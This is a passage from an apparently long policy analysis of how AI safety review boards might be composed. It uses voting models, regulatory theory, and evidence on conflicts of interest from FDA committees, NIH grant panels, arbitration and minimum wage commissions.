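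The model also assumes that both experts know the truth. A campaigner who has never seen the unreleased AI system can question a developer's reasoning but can't contradict its account of what happened in testing. A former employee or an outside tester could do both, so either might be a more useful opponent than a better-known critic.

### Nine votes on an unsafe model

In all of these models, the advocates only supply information and somebody else decides, but on an interest-balanced board they usually vote as well. An example with invented numbers shows how much harm their votes can do. Nine members decide by majority whether to stop a model that is in fact unsafe, so five must vote against release.

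First, suppose that all nine are impartial, that each judges correctly with probability 0.7, and that their errors are independent. The probability that exactly *k* of them vote to stop the model is

C(9, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(9 − *k*),

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of nine. Adding the results for five, six, seven, eight and nine votes gives

0.1715 + 0.2668 + 0.2668 + 0.1556 + 0.0404 ≈ 0.90.

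The board does much better than any of its members because their individual mistakes tend to cancel out. This idea goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet.

Now suppose that three members always vote for release, three always vote against, and three are neutral. The fixed votes cancel, and the board stops the model if at least two of the three neutrals judge correctly:

(3 × 0.7² × 0.3) + 0.7³ = 0.441 + 0.343 ≈ 0.78.

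Three impartial people would have the same chance of stopping the model by themselves. If one seat moves from the side against release to the side for it, the fixed votes become four to two, and all three neutrals have to vote to stop the model. The board's chance of stopping it then falls by more than half, to 0.7³ ≈ 0.34.

So far the advocates have contributed only their votes. Suppose that their evidence and arguments raise each neutral's accuracy to 0.85. The evenly divided board now reaches

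(3 × 0.85² × 0.15) + 0.85³ ≈ 0.94,

which is better than the impartial board. It overtakes the impartial board when the neutrals' accuracy is about 0.81, so the advocates have to eliminate slightly more than a third of the neutrals' errors. On the lopsided board, the neutrals would need an accuracy of nearly 0.97. The table also includes the opposite case, in which the model is safe and the board ought to release it.

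| Board | Neutrals' accuracy | Stops an unsafe model | Releases a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine impartial members | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Three for release, three against, three neutral | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Three for release, three against, three neutral | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Four for release, two against, three neutral | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Four for release, two against, three neutral | 0.85 | 0.61 | Over 0.99 |

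If most of the models the lopsided board reviews are safe, it could build up a long record of correct decisions before an unsafe model exposed the board's weakness.

All the benefit on the even board comes from the advocates' evidence rather than their votes. Nine impartial members who heard the same evidence and also reached an accuracy of 0.85 would stop the unsafe model with probability 0.99. Giving advocates votes therefore needs a different justification, such as that they might not take part without one, or that the losing side might not accept the result.

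Real members are less rigid than the fixed voters here. An industry representative might vote against a release that would embarrass the whole industry, and every such vote would improve the even board's results. Members who call themselves impartial may also lean one way.

### One misleading file

The impartial board's 0.90 depends on its members making independent errors. That is unlikely if they all work from a file the developer prepared.

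Suppose the file on an unsafe model is sound in four cases out of five, and that each member who reads a sound file judges correctly with probability 0.85. In the fifth case the developer has left out the worst results, and each reader has only one chance in ten of noticing the danger. Each member is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, since

(0.8 × 0.85) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.70.

But now the members tend to be wrong together. With a sound file, nine impartial members stop the model with probability 0.994. With a misleading one, they do so less than once in a thousand cases. Overall the probability is

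(0.8 × 0.994) + (0.2 × 0.001) ≈ 0.80.

Adding more members would hardly help. Even a board of a thousand could not get above 0.80, because almost all its members would make the same mistake whenever the file was misleading.

If the advocates on the evenly divided board have only the same file, that board does even worse, at about 0.76. The result can change if the members who oppose release have their own source, such as an outside laboratory or an employee willing to talk. If exposing a misleading file brings the neutrals' accuracy back to 0.85, the divided board overtakes the impartial one when those members expose slightly more than a fifth of the misleading files, and reaches 0.85 when they expose half.

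An impartial board could get the same help from its own testers. If the testers exposed half of the misleading files, the board would reach about 0.90. When all members depend on the developer, that is a strong reason to seek independent evidence but a weaker reason to appoint interested members, unless they are the only people likely to look for it. The UN's panel cannot demand companies' data, so it depends on the companies however its seats are divided.

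### Giving the public interest a seat

The formal models assume that the decision-maker wants the right answer. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) addresses the risk that a regulator will stop wanting it. It argues that regulation works best when the regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly and learn to cooperate. The company then solves the real problem instead of following the letter of the rules, and the regulator overlooks technical violations. But repeated dealings also give the company time to win the regulator over.

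Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies and found that agencies prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors to the same firms, and hired inspectors from the industry. Either healthy cooperation or capture could explain this pattern. A body that reviews the most advanced AI models would have most of these features, because only a few companies build such models and many of the experts have worked for those companies.

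Ayres and Braithwaite do not treat every form of capture as harmful. In their model, a captured regulator gives weight *a* to the company's interests and 1 − *a* to its own original aims, and the effect of capture depends on the size of *a*. Suppose the regulator scores 3 if both sides cooperate, 2 if both are hostile, 4 if it is harsh to a cooperative company, and 0 if it is lenient to a cheating one. The company's scores mirror these.

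- The regulator stops being harsh to a cooperative company when 4(1 − *a*) is less than 3, so when *a* is above 0.25.
- It starts to tolerate cheating when 4*a* is greater than 2, so when *a* is above 0.5.

When the regulator's sympathy for the company lies between the two values, it makes the regulator more reasonable, and the public benefits. Above 0.5, the regulator lets the company cheat. With other scores the order can reverse, so that the regulator starts tolerating cheating at a lower level of sympathy than it needs to become reasonable.

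The usual defences against capture, such as rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion, also make it harder for regulators and companies to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping the close relationship and adding a third party, an arrangement they call tripartism. A public-interest group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and the same right to take the company to court. It could act against the company directly or expose a regulator who failed to. Because the group's leaders might also be captured, other groups and other candidates within the group should be able to compete for the seat.

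The group can have interests of its own, as a trade union does in workplace safety. The book also suggests an association of car rental firms as a watchdog on the quality of cars. For AI, hospitals and banks that buy models could similarly monitor their reliability, but they would be less useful on dangers that fall mainly on people who aren't their customers.

Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical. They warn that it fails where the weaker party has no power or information of its own, and they would have governments pay for that party's technical advisers. According to *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, the proposal underrates the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and so is unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare.

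Full access to information is probably the hardest part of the proposal to grant in AI. A union's safety representative can inspect a dangerous machine without making it more dangerous, but an AI regulator's files may contain trade secrets or describe how to get round a model's safeguards. The government could vet the group's staff and bind them to secrecy, but this would give the government some control over who watched it. Secrecy would also make it harder for the group to prove to its members that it still represents their interests.

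### Who organises and who cannot

An interest-balanced board needs people to represent each interest. The economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups with a common interest often fail to organise, because each person gets the benefit whether or not she contributes. In his encyclopedia entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) contrasts these with small groups. Two large firms that share the gain from a tax loophole equally each have a good reason to lobby for it, whereas each person in a group of a million gets only a millionth of the gain from her own effort.

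Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost five AI developers $1 billion in total and save 100 million users the same amount. Each developer would gain $200 million from defeating the rule, so it would be willing to spend a few million on doing so. Each user would lose $10, which is less than the value of the time it takes to find out about the rule. The board will probably hear only from the developers, even though the users have as much at stake in total.

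Large groups do sometimes organise, usually by offering something that only members receive. Olson's examples include unions that make membership a condition of employment and farm organisations that deduct dues from members' cooperative rebates. Doctors and lawyers have professional associations, but such incentives are less available to the unemployed and to people trying to enter a profession. A board that gave seats to existing organisations might therefore hear from employed software engineers but not from the graduates whom companies never hired.

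An appointing authority can partly correct this by creating and funding a seat for users. But its holder would still have no organisation to tell her what users want or to replace her if she ignored them. Olson also observed that the member of a group with the most to gain often bears most of the cost, while the rest contribute little or nothing. If one large foundation pays for most of the research on the public's side, its priorities may be treated as the public's.

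Future people are an extreme case. They may have more at stake than anyone if a mistake with AI is permanent, but no incentive or subsidy can organise people who do not exist yet. They cannot appoint or dismiss a delegate, so nobody can represent them in Pitkin's formal sense. Somebody could still act in their interests, but opposing members could both claim to do so. One might say that future people need protection from a catastrophe, and another that a delay would deprive them of medical discoveries. The board's neutral members would have to judge between these claims on their merits.

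### The cost of keeping interested people out

The arguments so far are reasons to include interested people. Excluding them also has costs, which Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, examined in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012). He argues against the legal maxim in the title, that no one should be a judge in his own case. He regards it as a half-truth because a well-designed institution needs several things besides impartiality, and more impartiality often means less of something else.

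An authority that excludes people with a stake in a decision tends to make less informed decisions, because those people have the strongest reason to learn about the subject. Courts accept this loss for juries, which exclude people who already know about a case, but a judge who has formed an opinion of the defendant during the proceedings may normally continue. In *Withrow v. Larkin*, the US Supreme Court allowed a medical board to investigate doctors and then rule on the charges itself, partly because strictly separating the two roles would have disrupted too many procedures that worked well.

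Neutral judges also cost money. In local tennis tournaments, players in the early rounds decide whether a ball on their side of the net was in, because referees for every match would be too expensive. Each player has some reason to be fair, since her opponent can retaliate. But Vermeule notes that this breaks down towards the end of a match, when little time remains for retaliation and the points matter most. AI developers that report their own incidents are in a similar position. A company might be honest about small faults for years to keep a regulator's trust, then hide a serious one just before its most valuable release.

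Vermeule therefore recommends the best level of precaution overall, which may be lower than the maximum. For an AI board, that level depends on how much knowledge it would lose by excluding a particular group. The loss seems bearable for current employees of AI companies, as the EU's panel suggests, but excluding everyone with a past job at one, a grant or a strong opinion would lose far more. Even a large loss may justify only letting these people give evidence, without giving them a vote.

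Sometimes no impartial person is available. The US Constitutional Convention faced this problem when it debated who should set the pay of members of Congress. James Madison thought it indecent for members to set their own pay, but he feared they would become dependent on the states if the states paid them. Alexander Hamilton said, "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." The convention let Congress set its own pay, and several delegates argued that the risk of abuse was low. Vermeule suggests that they may have expected the public to watch such visible salaries.

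An AI board's budget raises the same problem. A board funded by developers depends on the companies it reviews, and one funded by the government depends on officials who may be promoting the industry or quarrelling with one of the companies, as Anthropic found in 2026. An irrevocable trust, like the one behind Meta's Oversight Board, only postpones the problem until the money runs low.

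## Do members with financial ties decide differently?

Even when a board's budget is secure, its members can have financial ties to the companies they review. The best evidence on whether such ties affect decisions comes from studies of the outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines. Their committees have only an advisory role, but they vote in public on one company's product. Members declare their financial interests before voting, so researchers can compare the ties with the votes. Most studies find that members with ties lean slightly towards approval. This tendency is much stronger among members who sit on an advisory board for the drug's maker but not for any of its competitors.

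### Votes on new medicines

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 FDA drug meetings held from 2001 to 2004. Peter Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the agency to get fuller disclosure. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one voting participant declared a tie, most often consulting work or an investment. Members recused themselves in about 1 per cent of their appearances.

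The researchers could analyse the votes at 76 meetings. They first compared whole meetings and found no relationship between the share of members with financial ties and the result. But an excellent drug will get a favourable vote whoever attends, so they also compared members who voted on the same drug at the same meeting. They had to leave out unanimous votes, which can't reveal a difference between members, and meetings where nobody had a tie, leaving 23 meetings.

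Members with any tie were 10 per cent more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. Members with a tie to a competitor were 20 per cent more likely, which is odd because approval would normally hurt the competitor. Ties to the drug's own maker had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings had members with such ties, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

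Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out members with the worst ties to the drug's maker but been less strict about ties to its competitors. They also suggest that a tie to any drug company may only indicate that a member thinks well of the industry. In that case, the money would not be the cause of her view, and requiring her to sell her shares would not change her vote.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. This was enough data to separate members with ties only to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, from those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. The results are odds ratios, which compare each group's odds of voting for the sponsor with the odds for members who had no ties. The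 last column converts them into probabilities, assuming a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| On an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

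Ties to competing firms might do less harm for several reasons. A member who consults for the sponsor and two of its competitors could both gain and lose from an approval. She also depends less on any one company, because she would still have other clients if the sponsor dropped her after a hostile vote. Members with ties to several companies may also differ from those with ties only to the sponsor, since several companies may hire an expert because she is good, while one company may keep a consultant because she likes its drug.

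The contrast is less certain than it looks, however. An odds ratio of 1.16 that misses statistical significance doesn't rule out bias, and the gap between 1.16 and 1.49 is modest. The figure for advisory boards is the most striking but hard to interpret, because companies presumably invite doctors who already admire their products, some of whom would have voted for the drug anyway.

Even the direction of the effect can depend on what counts as a tie. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found a weak lean towards approval among members with ties under the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict, but under a broader definition these members were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Cooper and Golec found stronger evidence that votes depended on other characteristics of members, such as expertise. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts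 of Interest on Expert Committees*, mentions links to advocacy groups, which financial rules may miss.

### Would the results have changed without them?

Lurie and colleagues recounted FDA panel votes without the members who had financial ties, and no result changed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the agency's supporters took this as proof that its conflict-of-interest policies were working.

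Excluding everyone who had a tie would have changed the margins, making the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. Part of this is arithmetic, though. If a panel votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three members with ties leave, the margin falls from 12 to 9 even if nobody was biased. Since many of the votes were unanimously in favour, the smaller margins are weak evidence of bias.

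Members with ties apparently did change the result of a meeting in 2005, just after the period of the study. The committee was considering the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56 per cent for members without conflicts. If only the members without conflicts had voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

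Both results make sense if ties matter mainly in close votes. Suppose nine members each have an even chance of voting for a drug. The drug then gets a majority half the time. If three of them have the ties that raise their chance to 60 per cent, it gets a majority 58 per cent of the time. If all three sit on the sponsor's advisory board and their chance is 83 per cent, the figure is 77 per cent. But if every member starts with a 90 per cent chance of voting for the drug, it gets a majority more than 99 per cent of the time with or without the ties. A board can therefore go for years without a tie changing a result until it gets a difficult case.

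Excluding people with financial ties can also leave a panel with less expertise. When an FDA committee considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart, no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict of interest. Congress later effectively excluded members with financial conflicts, and *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* reports a sharp drop in the average expertise of those who remained. Pham-Kanter notes that another law had relaxed the rules by 2014.

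Lurie and colleagues think that the FDA could have found more people without ties. On seven of the 16 committees they studied, members declared a conflict in no more than a fifth of their appearances, compared with 51 per cent on the anaesthetics committee. The variation suggests that effort to find independent experts matters, but they may also be easier to find in some branches of medicine than in others.

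### Reviewers who know the field too well

The economist Danielle Li measured the benefits and drawbacks of having panel members who are close to the work they judge. She studied the panels of scientists who score research grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The scores largely decide who gets the money, because each institute funds applications in order of score until its budget runs out. The ties she studied are intellectual rather than financial. A reviewer who works in the same area as an applicant may understand the proposal better, but may also want that area to get more money.

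The two effects leave different traces in the data. Suppose that half of all applications are good and half are weak, and that reviewers from other areas fund 30 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the weak ones. The figures are invented, but they show what to look for:

- If reviewers from the same area are only better informed, they might fund 40 per cent of the good applications and 10 per cent of the weak ones. The overall rate stays at 25 per cent, but the gap between good and weak widens.
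- If they are only biased, they might fund 35 per cent and 25 per cent. The overall rate rises, and the gap stays the same.
- If they are both, they might fund 45 per cent and 15 per cent.

In the last case, 75 per cent of the funded applications are good, compared with 60 per cent when the reviewers come from other areas. The panel does better with the biased experts, but a good application from a field with no friend on the panel is less likely to be funded than an equally good one from a field that has one.

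To use this method, Li needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Scientists applying for the large grants she studied have often nearly finished the research, so they tend to publish it whether or not they get the money. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) matched the titles of almost 100,000 applications with articles that the same applicants published too soon afterwards for the grant to have affected them. She used the number of citations these articles later received as a measure of quality.

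Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Scientists whom many reviewers cite are probably better scientists, so she had to separate the effect of closeness from that of quality. The panels have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. She could therefore compare two applicants at the same meeting who had each been cited by, say, two reviewers, where one applicant's reviewers were permanent and the other's temporary. The equal number of citations suggests that the applicants are equally good, so a difference in their success should come from the influence of the reviewers who know their work.

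In the 2013 version, each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as a considerable improvement in the application's quality would have. Panels were also much better at telling good applications from weak ones when a permanent member worked in the area. If the NIH had treated these applicants as if no influential reviewer knew their work, the research it funded would have been 2 to 3 per cent worse, measured by citations and publications.

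The published version, Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. That caution seems right, because the net gain is small and citations are an imperfect measure of quality. A fashionable field may produce many citations and also fill the panels. Li also told the American Economic Association, in *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), that a clubby field may discourage newcomers, and the citations of existing applicants can't measure that loss.

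An average is also a poor guide for a board whose main job is to prevent rare disasters. The NIH funds thousands of projects, so if bias leads it to fund a disappointing one, better choices elsewhere can make up for that. But better judgment on a hundred harmless AI models could not make up for approving one that caused a catastrophe.

### Experts whom one side chooses

In the studies of FDA committees, it is hard to tell whether a tie changed members' judgment or the company had picked people who already agreed with it. An experiment can separate the two by assigning experts to sides at random. In 2013 the psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from their files. They told some that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. The prosecution group tended to rate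 the offenders as more dangerous. The difference was larger on the test that left more to the scorer's judgment.

Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, ran a similar experiment on arbitrators, private judges who settle disputes outside the courts. In a typical dispute between a foreign investor and a government, each side appoints one arbitrator, a third presides, and the tribunal's decision is binding. Puig and Strezhnev gave professional arbitrators a short invented case and asked who should pay the costs. They told some participants which party had appointed them and told the others that they would not know. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, an account of the experiment by Puig, 266 people took part. Participants who knew who had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay.

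The experiment isolates what Puig calls the affiliation effect, the tendency of arbitrators to favour whoever appointed them. Real cases also involve a selection effect, because each side looks for an arbitrator who already sympathises with it. Hiding the appointer's name would reduce only the affiliation effect, and perhaps not for long, since an arbitrator may guess from the arguments which side appointed her.

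The lawyer Albert Jan van den Berg looked for signs of partisanship in about 150 published arbitration decisions, and restates his findings in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (2015). In 34 of the decisions, an arbitrator appointed by one of the parties had written a separate opinion, and in every case the losing side had appointed that arbitrator. If the winner's and the loser's appointees had been equally likely to write one, the chance of this would be about one in 17 billion.

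So chance can't explain the pattern, but it doesn't follow that the arbitrators were dishonest. Rogers (2023) objects in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality* that van den Berg counted every separate opinion as a dissent. In one case, the arbitrator disagreed only about how often interest should compound. Rogers also points out that 78 per cent of the decisions had no separate opinion, so most of the arbitrators appointed by losing parties had accepted the result. Van den Berg replies that the rate of dissent was still far above the roughly 8 per cent found in commercial arbitration.

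More recent data show a weaker pattern. Peinhardt and Miller (2026), in *Dissenting for career advancement*, traced the careers of 472 arbitrators up to 2022 and looked at each arbitrator's first dissent. Among arbitrators appointed by investors, 70 per cent of these dissents favoured the investor, and among those appointed by governments, 76 per cent favoured the government. They think differences in the cases or in how they classified opinions may explain why their figures are lower than van den Berg's.

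Arbitrators may also have a career motive for dissenting. After a first dissent, an arbitrator's later roles were more likely to be as one side's appointee, by 11 percentage points for investors and 28 for governments. They were 17 points less likely to be as tribunal president, a role that requires both sides' trust. This is a correlation, and arbitrators with strong opinions might have had such careers without dissenting. But it fits the idea that an arbitrator who dissents advertises herself to future clients and damages her reputation for neutrality.

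Appointers sometimes apply pressure more directly. Rogers describes a case that a Canadian funeral company brought against the United States under the North American trade agreement, NAFTA. The arbitrator appointed by the United States, a former federal judge, later recalled officials telling him, "You know, judge, if we lose this case we could lose NAFTA." The United States won. That doesn't show whether the remark affected his decision, but the remark suggests that the officials thought they could influence him.

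Rogers nonetheless defends the practice. She argues that arbitrators belong to a small, polite profession in which a tribunal can agree too quickly, and that a member with a reason to object makes the others examine their reasoning. She also cites a survey in which 79 per cent of respondents said that appointing an arbitrator gave a party more confidence in the process. She considers one side's appointee acceptable partly because the other side has one too. The experiments can't test this, because they measured individuals' answers and not the decisions of a full tribunal. Two opposite leanings might cancel out and leave the decision to the president. An arbitrator might also behave differently over two or three years of a real case than in a short survey.

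### Does disclosure help?

A 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore suggests that disclosure, the most common remedy for ties like these, can backfire. People guessed the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance, after hearing suggestions from advisers who had examined it up close. The advisers suggested about $16 on average when the experimenters paid them for accurate guesses, and about $20 when they paid them for high guesses. When the guessers also knew that the advisers were paid for high guesses, the advisers suggested about $24.

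The guessers discounted the advice once they knew about the payment, but by less than the advisers had inflated it. On average they guessed higher than people who did not know about the conflict, and they earned less money. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. They may also have felt freer to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

In later experiments, Loewenstein and Sunita Sah found that disclosure had a benefit when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, which they could not do in the first experiment. More advisers turned the conflict down when they had to disclose it, so that they had nothing to declare. In other work, Sah found that disclosure made advisers less biased in settings where it reminded them of a duty to put their clients first.

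The FDA tightened its disclosure rules in January 2002, but Lurie and colleagues found little change afterwards in how many members had ties or how often the FDA restricted or recused them. Before the change, an official usually announced only that a member had a waiver. Under the new rules, members at meetings about a specific product had to reveal the type of tie, a range for its value, and whether it was with the sponsor or a competitor. Nearly all complied. The rules didn't require members to name the competitor, and the share of cases in which anyone named it fell from 54 per cent to 1 per cent.

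A board's members are better placed than the guessers to correct for a colleague's bias, since many are experts and can question her reasons, but they have to know about her tie. Members of research ethics boards at US hospitals and universities, which can stop a study on human subjects, have not always disclosed their ties. In a survey that Eric Campbell and colleagues published in 2006, 36 per cent of members had had a tie to industry in the past year. Some had seen their board review a study from a company they had a tie with, or from one of its competitors. Nearly a quarter of these members never disclosed the tie, and about a third of those with a vote had voted on such studies at least occasionally.

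The survey didn't measure whether the ties affected any decision. More than 85 per cent of members said they had never thought a colleague's tie had inappropriately influenced a decision. That is only mildly reassuring, because Puig and Strezhnev describe the affiliation effect as a cognitive predisposition, and people can have one that neither they nor their colleagues notice.

### From medicine and arbitration to AI

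AI boards may leave more room for bias than drug committees. An FDA panel usually has clinical trial data, while an AI board may have to decide whether a test measures anything relevant to real danger. The forensic experts' bias was larger on the test with looser scoring, so a financial tie is likely to matter more when a board judges whether a model has adequate safeguards than when it checks whether the model passed a fixed test. A board could reduce the problem by agreeing on what would count as a failure before anyone sees the results.

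The finding that ties to several companies do less harm applies best to the review of a single model. A professor with grants from three competing AI developers has mixed interests when one of them wants to release a product. But if the board is writing a rule that would cost all three money, all three ties give her a reason to oppose it, and she may be a worse choice than someone with a tie to only one of them. Similarly, the four technology company employees on the UN's panel have different interests in a report about one company's accident, but they may share an interest in opposing a finding that all advanced models need stricter control.

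The experiments on experts chosen by one side apply most directly to the private verifiers that some lawmakers want AI developers to hire. Such a verifier would be like an arbitrator appointed by one party, but without an opposing appointee or a neutral president. Having officials assign the verifiers would deal with the selection effect and much of the affiliation effect. Verifiers could also do some of the work blind, scoring answers from several models without knowing which developer made which model or who was paying them. This would be harder for tests that need close contact with the developer's staff.

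Li's results apply most clearly to panels that award grants for AI safety research, where reviewers would often judge work close to their own. They give weaker support for seating a developer's employees on a board that reviews the developer's model. Employees have money at stake as well as a preference for their own field, and the benefit Li found was small even without a financial stake.

Groups that speak for the public can also have financial ties. Of the members of the public who addressed the FDA's committees, 37 per cent disclosed a financial conflict, a higher rate than among the voting members. In at least 32 cases, a patient group acknowledged receiving money from a company that the meeting could affect. Patients and consumers also have their own representatives on the committees. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) observe in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient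 and consumer representatives* that the FDA has focused less on these members' possible conflicts than on those of its scientists. An AI board that reserved a seat for civil society would need to ask who funds the organisation that fills it, and whether those donors hold shares in AI companies.

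## How have boards made up of opposing interests performed?

Several public bodies have long records of how a whole board behaves when its members want different things, which studies of individual votes don't show. Britain and Germany ask employers and unions to agree on a minimum wage. The United States puts fishers on the councils that limit fishing, and bankers on the boards of its regional central banks. American states also let members of many professions license their own competitors, usually with no opposing side on the board. A case involving one of these boards, made up mostly of dentists, reached the Supreme Court.

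### Britain's Low Pay Commission

The Low Pay Commission recommends minimum wage rates to the British government every autumn. According to the UK government, three of its nine members have an employee or trade union background, three have an employer background, and three are independent specialists. If the members split along these lines, either side would need two of the three independents to reach a majority of five. A demand that the independents find unreasonable is therefore unlikely to win a majority.

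The commission can only advise, but ministers take its advice seriously. In 2024 it submitted its recommendations on a Friday, and the government announced the following Tuesday that it had accepted them.

All nine members of the Low Pay Commission agreed on its first recommendations in 1998. Eurofound, an EU research agency, considered their agreement important on such a controversial issue. The commission again reached a consensus when one of its three worker seats was empty, though it said the vacancy had made the task harder (Low Pay Commission, 2024). In *National Living Wage and National Minimum Wage Rates for 2026* (Low Pay Commission, 2025), the chair described the new rates as "the agreed view of the whole Commission". These were the commission's first recommendations with a full membership since October 2022.

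One explanation is that all the members serve "in an individual capacity", as the Low Pay Commission puts it. They are trustees rather than delegates, so a union official can draw on what she knows about low-paid work and still accept a lower figure than her union wants. The union remains free to complain about the result.

Selection probably contributes to the unanimity too. The UK government advertised for new members able to "work to achieve a shared consensus and accept collective responsibility". Someone who would rather lose a vote than sign a compromise is unlikely to be appointed. Collective responsibility also makes the unanimity harder to interpret, because a member who disliked the final figure would be expected to stand by it.

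The government also leaves the members less to disagree about. For 2026 it told them that the main rate must not fall below two-thirds of median earnings, so they had to agree on a forecast of median earnings, which is easier than agreeing on how much a low-paid worker deserves. They settled on £12.71 an hour, a rise of 4.1 per cent.

Pay for younger workers left more room for bargaining. The government wanted everyone aged 18 or over to get the main rate eventually, but also worried about youth unemployment. Moving 20-year-olds to the main rate at once would have raised their minimum by more than 25 per cent, which the commission thought too risky. It recommended a rise of 8.5 per cent for everyone aged 18 to 20, and proposed moving 20-year-olds to the main rate in 2027 and the others in 2028 or 2029, if the economy allowed. Wage disputes suit this kind of compromise because the two sides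 can move by pennies and spread a change over several years.

Nobody on the commission speaks for unemployed people, who lose out if a higher minimum wage makes employers hire less, or for customers, who pay part of the cost through higher prices. The independent members are best placed to consider these groups. In 2025 the commission judged that recent rises had not significantly reduced employment, but it was assessing the effect of its own advice and complained about weak official data. The UK government's *Low Pay Commission Triennial Review* examined whether the body was still needed, and the government kept it. Ministers evidently find the arrangement useful, but that doesn't show that the rates were right.

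### Germany's Minimum Wage Commission

Germany's commission, the Mindestlohnkommission, has a chair, three voting members from each side, and two academic advisers who cannot vote. Under the minimum wage law, the chair abstains at first. If neither side gets a majority, she proposes a compromise, and she votes only if that also fails to get a majority. She therefore fills alone the role that three members share in Britain.

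The German commission has more power than the British one. The government can put the commission's decision into force or decline to, but it cannot set a different figure. Parliament can still change the minimum wage by law, as it did in 2022, when the governing coalition raised it to 12 euros an hour from October without going through the commission.

The commission's next decision broke the consensus. On June 26, 2023, the chair proposed a minimum wage of 12.41 euros an hour from January 2024 and 12.82 euros from January 2025. The employers voted for the proposal and the unions against it, and the Mindestlohnkommission (2023) attached the unions' dissenting statement to its decision. The union federation DGB protested in *Mindestlohnanpassung bringt Kaufkraftverluste* (2023) that this had never happened before. The first step raised the wage by 3.4 per cent in a year when German prices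 rose by about 6 per cent.

The employers' federation, the BDA, said that the 2022 law had overridden wage agreements that companies and unions had already signed. It welcomed the 2023 decision as a return to the commission's usual method of following wages negotiated across the economy. Each side was defending a reasonable standard, the cost of living for the unions and negotiated pay for the employers, and the commission had no agreed way to choose between them.

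In *Mindestlohnkommission*, Schulten (2023) called the result a Pyrrhic victory for the employers. He works for a research institute close to the unions, but later events partly supported his view. In January 2025 members from both sides agreed on new rules of procedure. According to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, the foundation that runs his institute, the commission was now to consider a target of 60 per cent of the median full-time wage as well as past pay agreements. That June the commission voted unanimously for a minimum wage of 13.90 euros from 2026 and 14.60 euros from 2027. The two steps added almost 14 per cent, compared with less than 7 per cent for the two steps of 2023.

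The seat formula was the same in both years, so it can't explain why the members split in 2023 and agreed in 2025. The new target gave them a common standard, much as the two-thirds rule does in Britain. The employers also had reason to fear that outvoting the unions a second time might lead to another law that bypassed them, because the parties that formed a government in 2025 had written that a minimum wage of 15 euros was achievable in 2026. In a statement to the Bundestag, the German parliament, one expert argued against such a law because the commission had already adopted the 60 per cent target by itself in its new rules.

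If the academics had had votes, they might have prevented the break in 2023, because the employers would have needed to persuade more than one neutral person. But the academics might equally have sided with the chair. As in Britain, unemployed people and consumers have no members of their own, and in Germany the chair is the only neutral member who can vote with their interests in mind.

### American fishery councils

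Eight regional councils write the plans that control fishing in US federal waters, and the Secretary of Commerce must approve them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026) explains that each council decides by majority vote. State fisheries officials and one federal official vote alongside members whom the Secretary appoints from governors' lists.

The law asks for a fair balance between commercial and recreational fishing but sets no formula. NOAA, which oversees the councils, counted 72 appointed members in its *2023 Report to Congress on the Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2024). Commercial and recreational fishing had 28 each, and the other 16 included scientists, lawyers and a tribal representative. The balance varies widely by council. In the Western Pacific, five of the eight appointees came from recreational fishing and one from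 commercial fishing. In the North Pacific, six of the seven came from commercial fishing. With the four officials, that council has 11 votes, so its commercial members could win any vote by themselves.

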